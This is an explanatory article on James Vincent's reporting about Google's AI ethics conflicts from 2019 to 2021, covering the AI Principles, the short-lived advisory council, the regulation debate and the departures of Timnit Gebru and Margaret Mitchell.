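# James Vincent's reporting on AI ethics conflicts at Google, 2019 to 2021

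## James Vincent and Google's AI ethics commitments before 2019

James Vincent is a UK-based journalist who covered artificial intelligence for the technology site The Verge until December 2023. Three of his articles there concern Google and the people who criticised its AI on ethical grounds. He published *The problem with AI ethics* (April 2019) eight days after Google announced a council of outside advisers on AI and one day before the company dropped it. *Google is poisoning its reputation with AI researchers* (April 2021) covers how Google damaged its standing by parting with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its research group on the social harms of AI. *Google made AI language the centerpiece of I/O* (May 2021) covers a developer conference where Google presented the kind of technology Gebru and Mitchell had criticised.

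All three concern whether an AI company can be trusted to police itself. Self-governance here means that a company sets and enforces its own rules for its AI, and no outside body can compel it to follow them. Google had written such rules before Vincent took up the subject, and he drew on the history of how it came to write them.

Before joining The Verge, Vincent was online science and technology editor at The Independent, a British newspaper. He stayed at The Verge about nine years, according to the text, though not the headline, of Chris Roush's *Vincent departing The Verge after eight years* (2023). His book *Beyond Measure* is a history of measurement and its effects on people. He has since written about AI and robot hype for magazines, including Harper's in 2025, and discussed humanoid robots on the radio programme Science Friday.

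The Verge ran many stories on these events, and Vincent's colleagues wrote several that readers might credit to him. Nick Statt wrote the report of the council's launch, *Google creates external advisory board to monitor it for unethical AI use*. *AI Ethics Needs Good Data* (2021) also lists Statt in its references as the author of the report of the council's end, on 4 April 2019. Between the two, The Verge published *Inside the Google employee backlash against the Heritage Foundation*. A copy in circulation has no byline, and nothing in it suggests that Vincent wrote it. The Google News listing of the first reports from December 2020 credits Zoe Schiffer with *Google fires prominent AI ethicist Timnit Gebru*. She also wrote The Verge's report of the apology over the affair by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Vincent seems to have published nothing on Gebru that December. His main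 reporting on her departure came in April and May 2021.

In both episodes, Vincent interpreted news that others had broken. He interviewed researchers and critics and argued about what the news meant for companies that write their own rules.

### Project Maven and the AI Principles

Google's written commitments on AI came out of a dispute with its own staff. Google supplied machine learning technology for Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that used AI to analyse drone images. Fortune (2019) noted that this analysis could also make drone strikes more accurate. Kate Conger and Dell Cameron reported Google's part in the programme in Gizmodo in March 2018. By April, 3,000 employees had signed an open letter opposing it, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). A Google employee later told BuzzFeed News, for *How Silicon Valley’s Angry Right-Wing Sends Its Message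 To Washington, DC*, that almost 5,000 had signed and that the signatures came "from all corners of the political field". The larger number may include people who signed after April.

The letter asked Google to cancel the project and to draft, publicise and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Google partly met both demands. In June it announced that it would let the Maven contract run out and not renew it, which fell short of cancelling it. The same month, Pichai published the AI Principles, a charter on how Google would and would not use AI.

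The charter had two halves. One set out seven aims, among them that AI should be socially beneficial, should avoid unfair bias and should be accountable to people. The other listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

1. Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm. Where Google saw a material risk of harm, it would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
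2. Weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose or use is to injure people or directly help to injure them.
3. Technologies that gather or use information for surveillance in violation of "internationally accepted norms".
4. Technologies whose aim goes against broadly recognised principles of human rights and international law.

The exclusions are more useful than the aims for judging whether Google kept its word. Almost any product can pass as socially beneficial, but a refusal to build something is definite enough that outsiders can sometimes check it. Even so, every exclusion requires a judgement, and the charter left Google to decide whether benefits outweighed risks, what a product's main purpose was, and which norms counted as accepted.

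Press accounts tended to make the pledge sound firmer than it was. The Week's *Why Google has dropped its AI ethics board*, for example, described a promise never to work on projects where AI could be used as a weapon, which would cover a great deal of software. The charter excluded only technology made or deployed mainly to injure, and Pichai wrote alongside it that Google would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The weapons clause does not obviously rule out Maven. Software that sorts drone footage is not a weapon, and whether it "directly" helps to injure someone depends on what the Pentagon does with the results and how many steps the reader allows between the software and the injury.

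Vincent criticized Google for creating its charter only after employees objected to the drone work. The dates support his account, and Fortune also traced the charter to the protest. A defender of Google could accept this chronology but see it as evidence that the company had some capacity to correct itself when staff objected.

Some evidence supports that kinder reading. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon contract for cloud computing. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles, and that parts of the contract were beyond its existing government certifications. The second reason makes the withdrawal weaker evidence of principle, because Google may not have qualified for all of the work and so had less to lose by declining it. Still, Google cited the AI Principles as a reason to turn down business four months after publishing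 them, and anyone who argues that they were only for show has to explain that.

### Dragonfly

Google faced a harder case in August 2018, two months after the AI Principles, when news broke of Project Dragonfly, a prototype search engine it had secretly developed for China with the country's censorship in mind. Employees circulated another open letter. In a covering email, which *Activism by the AI Community* quotes, two of them complained anonymously of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" and said that staff protest against each new project could not be the only safeguard.

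Their complaint points to a weakness in the optimistic reading of Maven, which is that employees can object only to what they know about. Fortune's feature on the 2018 protests listed business decisions made in secret among the grievances that had built up that year, and the protests over both Maven and Dragonfly followed disclosures. If the projects had stayed hidden, staff and the public could not have found out about them through the AI Principles, which did not require Google to publish a list of the projects it had reviewed or its reasons for approving them.

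Vincent used Dragonfly as his main evidence that the charter had not changed Google's conduct. He wrote that after publishing the charter, Google kept developing a search engine that many people think infringes human rights. He also reported Google's position in April 2019 that work on the project had stopped, and noted that employees' reports contradicted it. His interviewees included Jack Poulson, a researcher who had resigned from Google over Dragonfly.

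The example is good but not conclusive, because the AI Principles covered only AI. Vincent wrote only that the search engine would "probably involve AI to some degree", and Statt had been just as cautious a week earlier. If filtering the results needed little or no AI, Google could have built Dragonfly without breaking its promise, though that would show how little the promise covered. If the project did depend on AI, the human rights exclusion seems to apply, which raises the question of who at Google was supposed to apply it and whether anyone did.

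In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over the company's handling of sexual harassment, including a $90 million payout to Andy Rubin, the founder of Android, whom a colleague had accused. The walkout helped end forced arbitration for full-time staff, who had been required to take such complaints to a private arbitrator instead of court. The protest wasn't about AI, but it fit the pattern of 2018, when the pressure that visibly moved Google's management came from its workforce, though no document or committee gave the workforce that role.

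### The Ethical AI team

During these disputes, Google also employed researchers to look for faults in AI. Margaret Mitchell founded the Ethical AI team, and Timnit Gebru joined her as co-lead in 2018. Gebru was already well known for co-writing a paper that showed facial recognition was less accurate at identifying women and people of colour, so its use could lead to discrimination against them. She had also co-founded Black in AI, a group for Black researchers in the field. Karen Hao, who covered Gebru's exit in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), described the team as one of the most diverse in AI.

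Most large technology companies now employ such groups, according to *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025). They typically work on fairness (whether a system encodes discriminatory bias), accountability (whether identifiable people answer for the harm a system does), and transparency (whether the people a decision affects can understand how the system reached it).

Mitchell, Gebru and their colleagues produced findings about what AI systems did, whereas Pichai's AI Principles set out Google's intentions. Such findings are much more awkward for a company, because they can show that a product it sells, or plans to sell, falls short of its stated aims. Google also required its researchers to get papers approved through internal review before submitting or publishing them. The team therefore needed Google's permission to publish the faults it found, which mattered a good deal in the departures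 of both leaders in 2020 and 2021.

### Ethics washing and the power to compel

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for corporate displays of concern for ethics that are meant to deflect criticism or regulation while conduct stays the same. Vincent took the term in 2019 from Ben Wagner, an assistant professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business who wrote the essay *Ethics as an escape from regulation*. Wagner told reporters that spring that the industry's ethics initiatives were "a new form of self-regulation without calling it that by name", as quoted in the Times-Republican's *Real or artificial?* (2019). Later that year, The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019) extended the accusation to universities, arguing that large technology firms had manipulated academic work on AI ethics for the same purpose.

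Vincent's use of the phrase changed. In 2019 he followed Wagner in explaining it as a strategy for avoiding government regulation. By May 2021 his own explanation was that technology companies talk loudly about ethics while "ignoring findings that hinder" their profits. The later version mentions research instead of regulation, which fits what had happened at Google in the meantime. Both versions criticize companies whose conduct doesn't match their public display of ethics.

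The charge of ethics washing is a claim about Google's conduct and an accusation of bad faith. Outsiders can examine the conduct, at least when projects leak, but mostly cannot examine the motives. Google's conduct in 2018 was mixed, since it left Maven and JEDI but worked on Dragonfly, and nothing public settles why it published the AI Principles when it did. Vincent's larger question about self-governance does not depend on Google's motives, because managers who sincerely believe in their charter may still break it when a large contract or an important product is at stake, if nobody can stop them.

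So the useful test for the bodies grouped under "AI ethics" is whether they have the power to compel. A charter has no such power. It binds a company only as far as someone with authority inside the company enforces it, and the company can rewrite it, as Google did with the AI Principles in 2025. Google's position in 2019 was that it had a way to enforce its charter. Kent Walker, its head of global affairs, referred in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) to an "internal governance structure and processes" for putting the charter into practice. Internal reviewers can stop a project, but they ultimately report to the executives who may want it.

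An internal research team has expertise and sees the technology up close, and its findings can embarrass its employer. But it cannot order changes to a product, and its members can lose their jobs. A regulator is outside the company and does not need its consent to act. Vincent cited the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, which in the last week of March 2019 charged Facebook with letting advertisers target housing advertisements by ethnicity. Facebook could contest the charge but had no power to dismiss the department. The department could act only because anti-discrimination law already covered the conduct, and a regulator without a statute behind it would have little more power over a company than an adviser has.

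Google chose a council of outside advisers, a decision Fortune traced partly to the backlash over Maven. Walker presented the council as a complement to the company's internal processes. Its members would be more independent than the Ethical AI team because they would not depend on Google for their careers, but they would have little power. Google planned four meetings and a published report on them, and The Verge noted that it was unclear how much weight executives would give the report.

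## The 2019 advisory council and Vincent's case against ethics boards

Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) on 26 March 2019 and dropped it on 4 April, before its first meeting. Vincent's *The problem with AI ethics* appeared in The Verge on 3 April, so he could not have used the council's collapse as evidence. His argument is therefore about ethics boards in general, with ATEAC as the latest example.

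### The council's nine days

Google chose eight members and planned four meetings for 2019, according to Walker. Five were academics: Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy; Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician; De Kai, who works on machine learning and language; Joanna Bryson, who works on psychology and AI; and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of digital ethics. The other three were William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state; Dyan Gibbens, who ran the drone company Trumbull; and Kay Coles James, who was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google wanted their advice on hard cases under its AI Principles, such as facial recognition.

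Trumbull developed autonomous systems for the defence industry, which was awkward less than a year after the Maven protests. Piper reported petitions to remove both Gibbens and James in *Google's brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart*. James drew far more anger. In an open letter that Fortune covered on 1 April, a group of Google employees described her views as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". Vincent also mentioned the objection that Heritage sponsored climate change denial.

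The employees thought James's politics mattered for AI in particular. In an anonymous interview for MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019), one of the letter's drafters argued that AI tends to fail the same groups that Heritage's policies target. The article also speculated that Google might have picked James and Gibbens to appease critics on the right, since Pichai met President Trump at about the time of the announcement. According to the letter, excerpted by Boing Boing (2019), the person at Google who took credit for appointing James gave "diversity of thought" as the reason. The employees called this "a weaponization of the language of diversity".

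Acquisti had already withdrawn on 30 March, tweeting that the council was not "the right forum" for him to work on fairness and inclusion in AI. He declined to say more, so it is unclear how much James's appointment influenced him. By the evening of 1 April, 855 Google employees and 143 others had signed the letter. Two days later, Vincent counted more than 1,700 signatures, without separating staff from outsiders. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) attributes the letter to 2,476 Google employees, which appears to be the final count.

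Floridi did not resign, but he publicly called James's appointment a "grave error" and said he had recommended her removal. Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) quotes his statement. Bryson was also willing to stay. Piper reported that when asked whether she was comfortable serving with James, Bryson answered that she knew "worse about one of the other people".

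Google closed the whole council rather than keep James or remove only her. In a note above Walker's original announcement, the company said that ATEAC could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that it would go "back to the drawing board" and look for other ways to get outside opinions.

Ben Wagner, the academic from whom Vincent took the term "ethics washing", told O'Brien and Lerman in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* that the closure reflected a wider understanding that a board needs an institutional framework to provide accountability. The petition is poor evidence of that understanding, because its signatories objected to who sat on the council, and many of them might have accepted an equally weak council without James. The closure does support Wagner's view that boards need such a framework, because Google could end the council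 whenever it liked and the members could not insist on even one meeting.

### Boards that can only advise

Vincent began with the boards' lack of power. Wagner told him that most ethics principles were "non-binding", which let companies agree that an issue was important and then carry on as before. Vincent added that a board gives a company something to point to when researchers find that its technology does harm. On this account, a powerless board can be worse than none, because it deflects criticism that might otherwise have changed policy.

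Rumman Chowdhury, who led work on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, told Vincent that universities and hospitals have developed review boards that serve the public interest, but that outsiders can't tell how technology companies put their boards together or whose interests those boards represent. She said ATEAC could only make suggestions and that its members "can't talk about it with the public".

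The remark about suggestions was correct, but the one about the public is hard to reconcile with Google's announcement. Walker had written that Google planned to publish a report summarising the council's discussions and would encourage members to share "generalizable learnings" in their other work. Vincent printed Chowdhury's remark without mentioning either commitment. She may still have been right about what mattered most, since a member could share general lessons but still be unable to disclose that Google had ignored advice about a particular product. Google would also have controlled the report. But Google's published plan was more open than Vincent's readers would have realised, and the council closed before anyone could see how much would be disclosed.

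His other example of secrecy was Aether, Microsoft's internal committee on AI ethics. Microsoft said it had cut off "significant sales" on the committee's recommendation, but never said which customers or uses it had turned away. Vincent concluded that only Microsoft knew where it drew the line. That is fair, but if Microsoft's account is true, the committee's advice cost the company revenue, which counts against his larger claim that boards don't change what companies do. Because of the secrecy, nobody outside Microsoft can check the account, and Vincent could not show that the committee had been ineffective.

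In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson wrote that critics had misunderstood the council's purpose. It was an advisory council, not an ethics board, she argued, and was never meant to have executive control of Google. The company had drafted a policy on face recognition and wanted outsiders to "stress test" it, and the members were going to spend their whole first meeting on this. She planned to ask whether the policy also covered other ways of learning about people, such as from their posture, laughter or use of a pen on a tablet. She thought the council's closure left everyone less safe, including the disadvantaged groups whose interests the protesters had invoked.

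Bryson concedes that the council had no power but disputes that this meant it would have no effect. A company that is still writing a policy may well take good advice, particularly if the advice costs little to follow. Her example is a plausible case of this, because the Google staff she spoke to seemed "profoundly disturbed" by what face recognition could do. But her account doesn't answer Wagner's worry about managers who understand the objection and have a commercial reason to overrule it. The public also couldn't have found out whether Google had taken the council's advice unless Google chose to say so.

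Vincent was closer to Bryson than his headline suggests. He wrote that the problems he described did not mean companies should abolish ethics boards. He argued that discussing good practice makes people more aware of the flaws in algorithms, and that it would be "foolish" to exclude companies that employ so many of the experts. He objected to treating boards as sufficient protection. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, took a similar position, telling O'Brien and Lerman that such initiatives were "a positive step rather than a fig leaf" but that their success depended on implementation, which was up to each company's chief executive.

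Several of the dozen experts consulted for MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* wanted a board with more authority. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness said the board must be able to refuse projects. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University doubted that four meetings a year could influence products that companies develop continuously. Her criticism would apply even if Google had followed all the advice it received.

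### Whether codes change behaviour

Vincent next argued that there was little evidence that codes of ethics affect conduct. He cited the research institute AI Now, which had described a "rush to adopt" such codes without any mechanism to back them up, and he summarised one experiment.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the effect of the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers and asked each to imagine joining a fictional company as a lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version of it. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 scenarios,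 on subjects like collecting user data and being honest with customers, and chose between two courses of action or said they were unsure.

The researchers compared the two groups' answers to each scenario, separately for students and professionals, and found no statistically significant differences. They repeated the analysis with only the students who had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the company description, and the result was the same.

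Vincent's summary was accurate. He described both groups correctly, including what the researchers told the control group, and his quotation that the code "had no observed effect" matches the paper. He also made clear that the problems and the firm were imaginary, which weakens the result because neither choice could cost the participants anything. He left out several other things that weaken it:

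- More than a third of the "developers" he mentioned were students.
- The groups were small, with between 29 and 56 people in each. In the scenario about user data, 15 of the 29 students who saw the code chose one of the options, against 12 of the 34 who didn't. A gap of 16 percentage points could be a real effect, but with so few people it could easily be chance.
- Some scenarios left the code almost nothing to change. Only one of the 63 students would have downloaded work data to a personal drive.
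- Earlier research in other fields was mixed. Several studies had found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and others had found no effect.

Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, told his university's news service (NC State, 2018) that the team was "unable to find any effect". This does not show that codes have no effect. The control group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment measured only what the text of the code added to that message.

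A programmer's answers to a questionnaire are also very different from a company's decisions about contracts. A corporate charter may have no effect on individual engineers and still give managers grounds to refuse a deal, or give protesting staff a promise to quote. ATEAC's critics used Google's stated values in this way. The study supports Vincent's doubts about codes that rely on employees reading them, but it did not test a company charter or an ethics board.

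McNamara and colleagues reported one positive finding that Vincent did not mention. They based one scenario on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software hid a car's pollution during official tests. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them had been willing to write software to evade a test. Students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site about software research, noted that the sample was "very small". Students who follow such news may also be more scrupulous to begin with. Still, the finding suggests that reporting on misconduct might influence engineers more than a code of ethics does.

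Vincent then turned from individuals to companies. He cited Maven and Dragonfly as evidence on Google. He contrasted IBM's work on reducing racial bias in facial recognition with reporting by The Intercept that police in the Philippines, where a war on drugs had killed thousands, had used IBM's surveillance technology as recently as 2016. He concluded that an interest in ethical algorithms does not stop companies from "assisting deeply unethical causes".

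The IBM example is weaker than it looks. By Vincent's own dates, IBM created its more diverse set of faces in 2018, two years after the latest police use he mentioned, so the example doesn't show that IBM's ethics work failed to restrain the company. It does show that a company can do admirable research on bias and also sell technology that police use for ugly purposes, which is a reason not to judge a company by its research. Dragonfly fits his argument better, because work on it continued after Google had published its charter.

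### The case for law

Vincent's remedy was government regulation. He called it "the only way to ensure real oversight and accountability" and attributed this view to many experts. Jack Poulson, the researcher who had left Google over Dragonfly, warned him that the row over ATEAC could make regulation harder. Both main US parties were worried about the power of technology companies, and Poulson thought a polarised argument about ethics would weaken that shared concern. "The major battle is accountability," he said. He also asked why technology companies "get to choose their own critics".

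The reaction from the right suggests that Poulson had reason to worry. The Heritage Foundation's *Google Caves to the Intolerant Left, Betraying Its Own Ideals* (2019) presented the affair as the silencing of a lone conservative. It quoted James's Washington Post op-ed, in which she recalled being one of two dozen black children who integrated a white Virginia school in 1961, where other pupils pushed her down the stairs and stuck her with pins. She wrote that the employees' hostility reminded her of that intolerance, and that they had made false accusations because they didn't want a conservative adviser.

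Heritage had a point about balance, since a council advising on technology that everyone uses should probably include people whose politics most Google employees dislike. Bryson, a self-described liberal, also defended political diversity on the panel. But Heritage never said in its commentary which accusations were false, and it didn't answer the employees' objection that James opposed legal protections for people whom AI systems were already likely to harm. Neither side in this dispute discussed what powers the council should have.

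Vincent cited the US government's action against Facebook as evidence that legislation was "proven to work". That claim was too strong, because nobody had ruled on the case when he wrote. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development had announced a charge six days earlier, on 28 March, which meant that it was making allegations for a judge to hear (HUD, 2019). It alleged that Facebook let advertisers exclude people from seeing housing advertisements by characteristics such as religion, sex and national origin, or by drawing a red line around their neighbourhood on a map. It also alleged that Facebook's own software used such characteristics to decide who saw an advertisement, even when the advertiser wanted a broad audience.

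Vincent also described the charge as the first application of federal anti-discrimination law in this area. But private plaintiffs were already suing Facebook, and the Justice Department, joined by HUD, had filed a statement in their case in August 2018. Earlier events would have supported his argument better. In 2016, the news site ProPublica reported that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude users by race. Facebook promised changes, but in 2017 ProPublica found that advertisers could still do this. Facebook then announced sweeping changes to its advertising system a week before HUD's charge, so the charge can't have prompted them, though the earlier legal pressure may have.

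The case took more than three years to end. Facebook chose to have it heard in federal court, and HUD passed it to the Justice Department, which filed a lawsuit and a proposed settlement on the same day in June 2022. By then Facebook had renamed itself Meta. Meta denied wrongdoing (Reuters, 2022), and no court ruled on whether it had broken the law. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum but a trivial sum for a company of its size. More seriously, it had to stop using one of its targeting tools for housing advertisements and build a system to reduce disparities in who saw them, under court oversight that the Justice Department said would last until 27 June 2026.

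For each sex and estimated racial group, Meta's new system compares the group's share of an advertisement's showings with its share of all advertising recently shown to eligible users. If men received 50% of all that advertising but only 40% of the showings of a particular advertisement, the gap is 10%. The system then adjusts the advertiser's bids to narrow the gap. For housing advertisements shown more than 1,000 times, Meta agreed to keep the gap below 10% in 91.7% of cases for sex and 81% for estimated race.

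Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested this from outside by buying the same advertisements with and without the system. In all 18 comparisons by race, the gap was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. So the law did eventually change how Facebook delivered housing advertisements. However, the advertisements reached about 10% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid about 12% more for each person reached. The researchers got better results for every group by dividing the budget equally between groups, which suggests that the lower reach and higher prices came from Meta's design and not from the aim of the settlement.

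The settlement also left Meta with considerable influence over its own supervision. Meta proposed and pays the outside reviewer, subject to the Justice Department's consent, and the reviewer works from summary figures that Meta supplies. Chowdhury had warned Vincent in 2019 that the companies lawmakers wanted to regulate held much of the relevant knowledge. Vincent inferred that companies might shape the rules, as they had shaped their ethics boards.

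Meta voluntarily extended the system to advertisements for jobs and credit, where the settlement set no targets. Imana and colleagues ran an advertisement for a hair product under each label. They estimated that Black users should have received about 42% of the showings. Black users received 43–44% under the housing label but 55–60% under the job and credit labels, not far below the 60–65% they received with no correction. The test used one advertisement shown to three audiences, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But it compares what the same company did with and without a legal obligation, and supports Vincent's case for law better than the charge he cited in 2019 does.

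## The departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell in Vincent's reporting

Google dropped ATEAC before its members had given any advice. The Ethical AI team had been working inside the company for three years when Google parted with the team's two leaders, so their departures are better evidence of how a company treats criticism from researchers it employs.

By then the team had some influence on products. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reported that Gmail's suggested replies had defaulted to "he" for an engineer, and that Google removed gendered pronouns from them after the team raised the problem. The team also helped persuade Google to limit a face recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs for almost any purpose. Google probably lost some revenue as a result. Vincent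 mentioned neither example, though both count in favour of self-governance.

### The Stochastic Parrots paper

In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written about the ethics of large language models. Bender hadn't, and they decided to write a paper together, with a graduate student, Mitchell and three other members of the Google team. Google had a commercial interest in these models. Its search engine already used one, BERT, to help interpret queries, and that month 40 employees met to discuss the technology's future without inviting anyone from Ethical AI.

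In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) reviewed earlier research to examine the risks of building larger language models and training them on more text. They reported no new experiments. They began with energy use, citing an estimate that training one model while automatically searching for its best design emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That procedure was unusually energy-intensive, whereas a single training run of BERT used about as much energy as a flight across America. Bender and colleagues argued that the people most exposed to climate change, such as residents of the Maldives, gain little from ever larger models of English.

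Bender and colleagues also argued that a huge collection of web text does not represent everyone. OpenAI built the training data for its model GPT-2 from pages linked on Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Crude filtering can make the imbalance worse. Another dataset excluded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words. This removed pornography and some hate speech, but probably also pages from LGBTQ communities that use some of the same words. They recommended that developers collect only as much text as they can afford to document.

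"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from the claim that a language model strings words together according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning, so they may trust fluent text for which nobody is accountable. In one case the paper cites, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The paper also argues that researchers were wasting effort on getting systems with no understanding of language to beat tests of language understanding.

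The claim about meaning has drawn the most fundamental objections. The blogger segyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, points out that it rests on one definition of meaning, as a relation between expressions and a speaker's intentions, and argues that the claim would be irrelevant even if it were true. The concerns about bias, energy and undocumented data don't depend on that claim, and Vincent's defence of the paper relied mainly on bias and energy.

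### How Gebru left

Gebru told several senior people about the paper while she was writing it. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it". What happened next, mostly as Simonite reconstructed it, was:

- **19 November 2020:** Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. She set a deadline of 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving.
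- **26 November:** Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, read her a list of objections, which Kacholia had told him not to send her. According to Gebru, the anonymous critics found the paper too casual and too bleak, and insisted that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems.
- **27 November:** Gebru sent a six-page reply and asked how she could revise the paper.
- **30 November:** Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had withdrawn it or removed the names.
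- **1 December:** Gebru offered to take her own name off if Google explained who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, once she had time to prepare her team. She also emailed a list for women at Google Brain, the lab that housed her team, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices".
- **2 December:** Kacholia rejected the conditions and ended Gebru's employment at once.

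Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Both agree that she had said she would leave if Google refused her conditions, but Google chose the date. Kacholia wrote that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects", and gave Gebru's message to the women's list as a reason. "Fired" is therefore the better word for what happened on 2 December, but Google's version is hard to understand without knowing about the ultimatum.

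Dean defended the decision in an email to staff the next day. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces it in full, alongside Gebru's message to the list. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, although internal review required two weeks. He also thought they had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased.

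The procedural complaint is weaker than it sounds. Dean himself said that someone at Google had approved the paper for submission, and several researchers told Bloomberg that the company enforced the two-week rule unevenly (*Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*).

Hao read the draft and found that it did mention several attempts to reduce costs and measure bias, though it argued that they were not enough. Dean could still have been right that it needed more of them, but missing references can usually be added, and Gebru had asked what to change. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, and it came out in March 2021 with 158 references, 30 more than in the draft. "Shmargaret Shmitchell" is among the names listed on it, and according to a note at the end, some of the seven authors had to remove theirs at their employer's request.

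Simonite could not establish who decided to suppress the paper, or why. Google told him that managers had withheld details of their objections because they feared Gebru would spread them around the company. One colleague described her conduct as "very far outside the norm", and she had spent two years pressing Dean and others about harassment and the treatment of women. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she didn't think "the end result was just about this paper". The affair is therefore a less clear example of censorship than it first appears, though the order to withdraw the paper came before her ultimatum and her email to the list.

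On 9 December, Pichai apologised to staff for the doubts that Gebru's departure had raised about their place at Google, and promised a review. NPR's *Google CEO Apologizes, Vows To Restore Trust After Black Scientist's Ouster* includes Gebru's response that he had not apologised for what Google did to her. By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a petition accusing the company of "unprecedented research censorship". A week after Pichai's apology, according to Fortune (2020), Gebru's former team asked Google to offer her a more senior post, to have Dean and Kacholia apologise, and to commit publicly to academic integrity, but she did not return.

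### Why Google dismissed Mitchell

Mitchell publicly blamed racism and sexism at Google for Gebru's departure. In January 2021 she used an automated script to search her work email for evidence of discrimination, and Google locked her out of its systems. It fired her on 19 February.

Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, reported that Google gave as its reasons for firing Mitchell that an investigation had found violations of its code of conduct and security policies, and that she had removed "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". Mitchell's lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Earlier, when Google suspended her access, the Alphabet Workers Union, to which she belonged, had said it was "concerned" about retaliation.

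A person familiar with the case told Bloomberg that Mitchell had been sending emails between her and Gebru about discrimination to a personal Google Drive account and other addresses. This fits much of what both sides said. Emails about how colleagues behaved would probably contain private information about them, and many companies would discipline an employee for copying such material. An employee might also copy it if she expected to need evidence against her employer. The public accounts don't show how much of the material was commercially sensitive, which matters a good deal in judging whether dismissal was proportionate.

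The day before Mitchell's dismissal, Google announced that Marian Croak, one of its most senior Black executives, would take charge of most of its work on responsible AI. Croak had previously told Gebru that the paper sounded interesting and asked for a copy. Bloomberg reported that on the day of the dismissal, Pichai told staff that Google would start grading executives on workforce diversity, and passed on Dean's apology for his handling of Gebru's exit. Google had partly conceded the complaint in Gebru's last email that leaders faced no accountability on diversity, but it conceded nothing about the paper.

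### Vincent's case in April 2021

Bengio resigned on 6 April. Vincent published *Google is poisoning its reputation with AI researchers* the following week and argued that Google had damaged its standing "badly, perhaps irreversibly".

Vincent reported that two academics, Scott Niekum of the University of Texas at Austin and Hadas Kress-Gazit of Cornell, had withdrawn from a Google research workshop. Another had refused a $60,000 grant. Simonite later identified him as Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI and had considered Mitchell and Gebru's team a "strong example" of corporate research when he applied. A fourth academic promised not to take Google's money in future. Two engineers had also resigned over Gebru's treatment. AI News (2021) had reported two such resignations in February, by an engineer named Kannan and by David Baker, an engineering director who had been at Google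 for 16 years.

Baker's account is the most telling in Vincent's reporting because he had never worked with Gebru or Mitchell and called his last couple of years at Google the happiest of his life. He ran the engineering group that dealt with problems such as spam in Gmail and fraudulent advertisements. He told Vincent that Gebru's treatment "definitely calls into question" whether Google could honestly examine the ethics of its technology. Bengio's reasons for leaving are less clear. He managed hundreds of people and had said he was "stunned" by what happened to Gebru, but Vincent noted that he did not mention the dismissals when he resigned.

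These are only a few people, and Kress-Gazit told Vincent the boycott was "a drop in the ocean" compared with the number of academics who work with Google. Other evidence suggests wider damage. The conference that accepted the paper dropped Google as a sponsor. Among Dean's staff, approval of his performance on diversity and inclusion fell 27 percentage points in a year, to 62%. The words "perhaps irreversibly" were still speculation two months after Mitchell's dismissal, and Vincent himself said later in the article that the long-term effect was impossible to calculate.

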